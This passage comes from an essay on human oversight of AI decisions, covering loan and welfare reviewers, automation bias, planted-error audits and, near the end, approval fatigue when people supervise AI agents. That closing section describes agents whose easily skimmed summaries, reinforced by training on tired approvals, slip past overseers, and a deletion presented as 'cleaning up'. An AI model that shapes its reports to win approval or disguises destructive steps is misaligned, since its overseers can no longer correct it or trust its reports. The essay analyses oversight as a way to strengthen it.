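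The monitor still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. An employer may therefore have good reason to use such an aid, but should not assume that the person using it will catch what it misses. Experience may not help. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 simulator study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation had not announced.

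Sterz and colleagues treat lapses of attention as a possible loss of self-control. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot stay focused, the oversight is ineffective, just as it would be if the overseer were severely sleep-deprived. The employer has to change the work, for example by making it more varied or giving people more say in how they do it, because telling them to concentrate will not fix the problem. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people in badly designed jobs may override good outputs to feel needed.

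Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks, sharing long tasks between several people and moving staff between work with and without AI. Regular unaided work would also preserve the skills an overseer needs to recognise a bad output. These are sensible precautions against fatigue, but nobody has shown how much they help people detect an AI system's mistakes, or how long the breaks need to be.

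An employer can look for signs of flagging attention in how long people spend on each case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people spend longer on complicated cases than on simple ones. An officer who spends the same 40 seconds on a sole trader's complicated accounts as on a salaried applicant's payslip probably isn't reading the accounts. Falling review times alone don't show that attention is flagging, since people also get faster as they learn the job.

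### Wanting to find mistakes

An overseer may have the power, knowledge and attention to correct an output and still prefer to leave it alone. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring while inviting only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people the system rates lower. Mitchell and colleagues propose separating the roles, so that nobody oversees an output they benefit from, and removing targets that reward people for getting through more work.

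A penalty for disagreeing is harder to place among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which overseers must file a report whenever they override an output. An overseer who doubts they could explain an override may let a bad output through, and the researchers count this as a problem of intentions. But an insurance case manager who fears dismissal for disagreeing may already have the right intentions, so her employer should remove the threat instead of training her to be more motivated.

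The bank could even out the paperwork by asking officers for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the software. Officers could then no longer avoid writing a report by agreeing.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to make people accountable, so that they expect to have to explain themselves. The best-known positive result is from a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who had to identify enemies in a simulation. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability eliminated the difference.

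In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, holding professional airline pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so a researcher's request for an explanation may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

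Skitka's report for NASA contains a similar correlation. Students who agreed that the automated monitor let them "off-load responsibility" missed more events that the monitor failed to announce and followed more of its wrong instructions. When people are as free to check as these students were, an employer should treat a weak sense of responsibility as a warning sign.

Accountability is therefore worth trying once the other conditions are in place. It has to cover the quality of decisions, because an officer who must explain only delays has no reason to examine cases more carefully. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

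### Measuring whether the oversight works

Many organisations can easily count how often their staff override a system, but they can't tell from the count alone whether staff overrode the right decisions. Over ten shifts, the loan officer sees 2,400 decisions, of which 72 are wrong. If he overrides 72, his override rate is 3%, the same as the software's error rate. He may have corrected every mistake, but if he chose the 72 at random, he corrected about two and spoiled about 70 good decisions.

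A low rate of disagreement is just as ambiguous. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* discusses RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct. Staff may be rubber-stamping the ratings, but agreeing with nearly all of them could also be reasonable if most are "low risk" and those are usually right. An inspector would need to know how often staff agree with the high-risk ratings and how often that agreement is correct.

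Changes in the disagreement rate can be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree less as they tire or as the work becomes more complex. The loan software's accuracy doesn't change during the day, so if the officer overrides it less often as each shift goes on and the mix of cases stays the same, he is probably getting tired.

The bank could plant mistakes among his cases to measure how many he catches, as in the warehouse example. Suppose it plants 20 in one shift and he catches five. His detection rate is 25%, but with so few planted mistakes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. The bank can reject the claim that he catches most mistakes, but it can't tell whether he is worse than a colleague who caught eight. If it planted 80 over several shifts and he caught 20, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 36%.

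He has time to check only one case in six, so if he chose at random, he would open about three of the 20 planted mistakes. He caught five, so his score of 25% does not show that he is careless. Before drawing any conclusion about him, the bank should repeat the test on days when he has only 40 cases. If he then catches 18 of 20, his workload almost certainly caused the low score.

Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planted errors, point out that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance instead of supporting oversight. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If the bank paid a bonus for each planted error caught, officers would learn what planted errors look like and might pay less attention to real ones.

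### When nobody should review each case

If the tests show that a reviewer cannot improve on a system's decisions, taking him out of the process may make more sense than giving him a better interface. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) provides some of the evidence for this. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had scored on a mathematics test. They worked from 20 profiles, each listing nine facts about a student, such as family background and favourite subject. For each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person.

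The researchers told participants, truthfully, that both sources were equally accurate on average. For 108 people, the estimate they received became their answer, while the other 184 could change it first. Participants earned more for accurate predictions but did not learn during the experiment how accurate they had been.

Letting people change a model's estimates made them more willing to use it. They chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change the estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to make changes also made their predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = .04). Yet people who could make changes rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not.

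These people changed 63% of the estimates, which an auditor might take as proof of active oversight. But they were less likely to change an estimate with a large error (60%) than one with a smaller error (64%), and when they did change it, they moved it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

That conclusion is fair for this task, but the task gave the monitors little chance of success. They had the same nine facts as the model and no expertise in American schools. The largest errors would mostly have involved students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing on the screen could have identified those students. The Allegheny screeners were in a better position because they had heard the phone call. Accuracy also fell by only 0.6 percentiles. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, their summary for Oxford Law Blogs,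 the researchers say that the trade-off is likely to depend on how reliable the system is and how much the monitor knows.

*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an analysis by MIT researchers of more than 100 experiments. Combining people and AI helped a great deal on some tasks. But when people alone did worse than the AI alone, giving them the final decision produced worse results than leaving it to the AI.

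A reviewer who can't improve the decisions mainly provides someone to blame. An organisation should therefore consider not having a person review each case if the system is more accurate than the reviewer when they disagree, the reviewer has no information that the system lacks, and the law permits it. The argument for this is stronger if the organisation will not pay for the time reviewers need to check the decisions.

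The loan officer could do more good by checking how the software performs overall. Suppose the bank sends out the decisions under its own name and has him thoroughly check 40 of them a day, chosen at random. After 20 days he has examined 800 and found about 24 mistakes. The bank then knows the error rate is probably between 2% and 4.5%, and he may notice that many of the 24 applicants live in the baker's part of town. He could not have seen that pattern while clicking through 240 files a day. But his audit becomes another pseudo-option if the bank doesn't act on what he finds.

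Refused applicants would still need someone to appeal to, because they know things that are not in the data. The person who hears appeals needs the time and authority that the original reviewer lacked. The families suing over nH Predict alleged that very few people appealed. If appeals are that rare, they cannot replace the audit.

Responsibility should then fall to a named senior manager who can suspend the software, sees the audit results and controls the budget for checking. This is supported by Sterz and colleagues' conditions, under which an overseer and the organisation using the system can both be responsible if each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the overseer lacks these, the people who chose the software and set the workload usually still have them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes automation bias to organisations and technical design as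 well as to users, so an inquiry that examined only the user would be incomplete.

### Overseers of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses which tools to use, such as tools for editing files, running programs or sending messages. Often, the person who set the task must also approve the risky steps. In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents makes effective oversight harder, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

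Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

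People can also lose skills through lack of practice. Vallor feared this would happen to moral judgement, and it could make people worse at noticing an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could in turn affect the agents. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. When a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, the developer counts the approval as a success. Even if no one intends it, training on such approvals favours similar summaries that are even easier to approve without thinking.

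The argument about workload is better supported than the one about decline. For decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, neither of which measures whether someone can still catch an agent's mistakes. They present the feedback loop as a possibility. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use such agents, notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Researchers could test whether supervising agents makes people worse at catching mistakes by giving them comparable sets of planted errors before and after several months of supervision, and comparing their results with those of people who spent those months doing the work themselves.

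Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because some users may adapt by giving agents only tasks whose results they can check.

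Their remedies include letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work before asking for a review, and setting limits within which it needs no approval. Both reduce the number of decisions a person has to make, so they can give each one more attention. They also point out that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and later audits do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so these measures can still work when that judgement is failing.

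Separating the roles is difficult for someone who uses an agent alone. A programmer who wants the task finished before she goes home both oversees the agent and benefits from its work, and she has no colleague to take over. The company that built the agent decides how often it interrupts her and what it shows her. If she approves a step that deletes a customer's records and later says it didn't feel like her decision, an investigator should look at the prompt she approved. She would have little excuse if it was a clear warning shown once that day, but a much better one if it was the two-hundredth request of the afternoon and described the deletion as "cleaning up".
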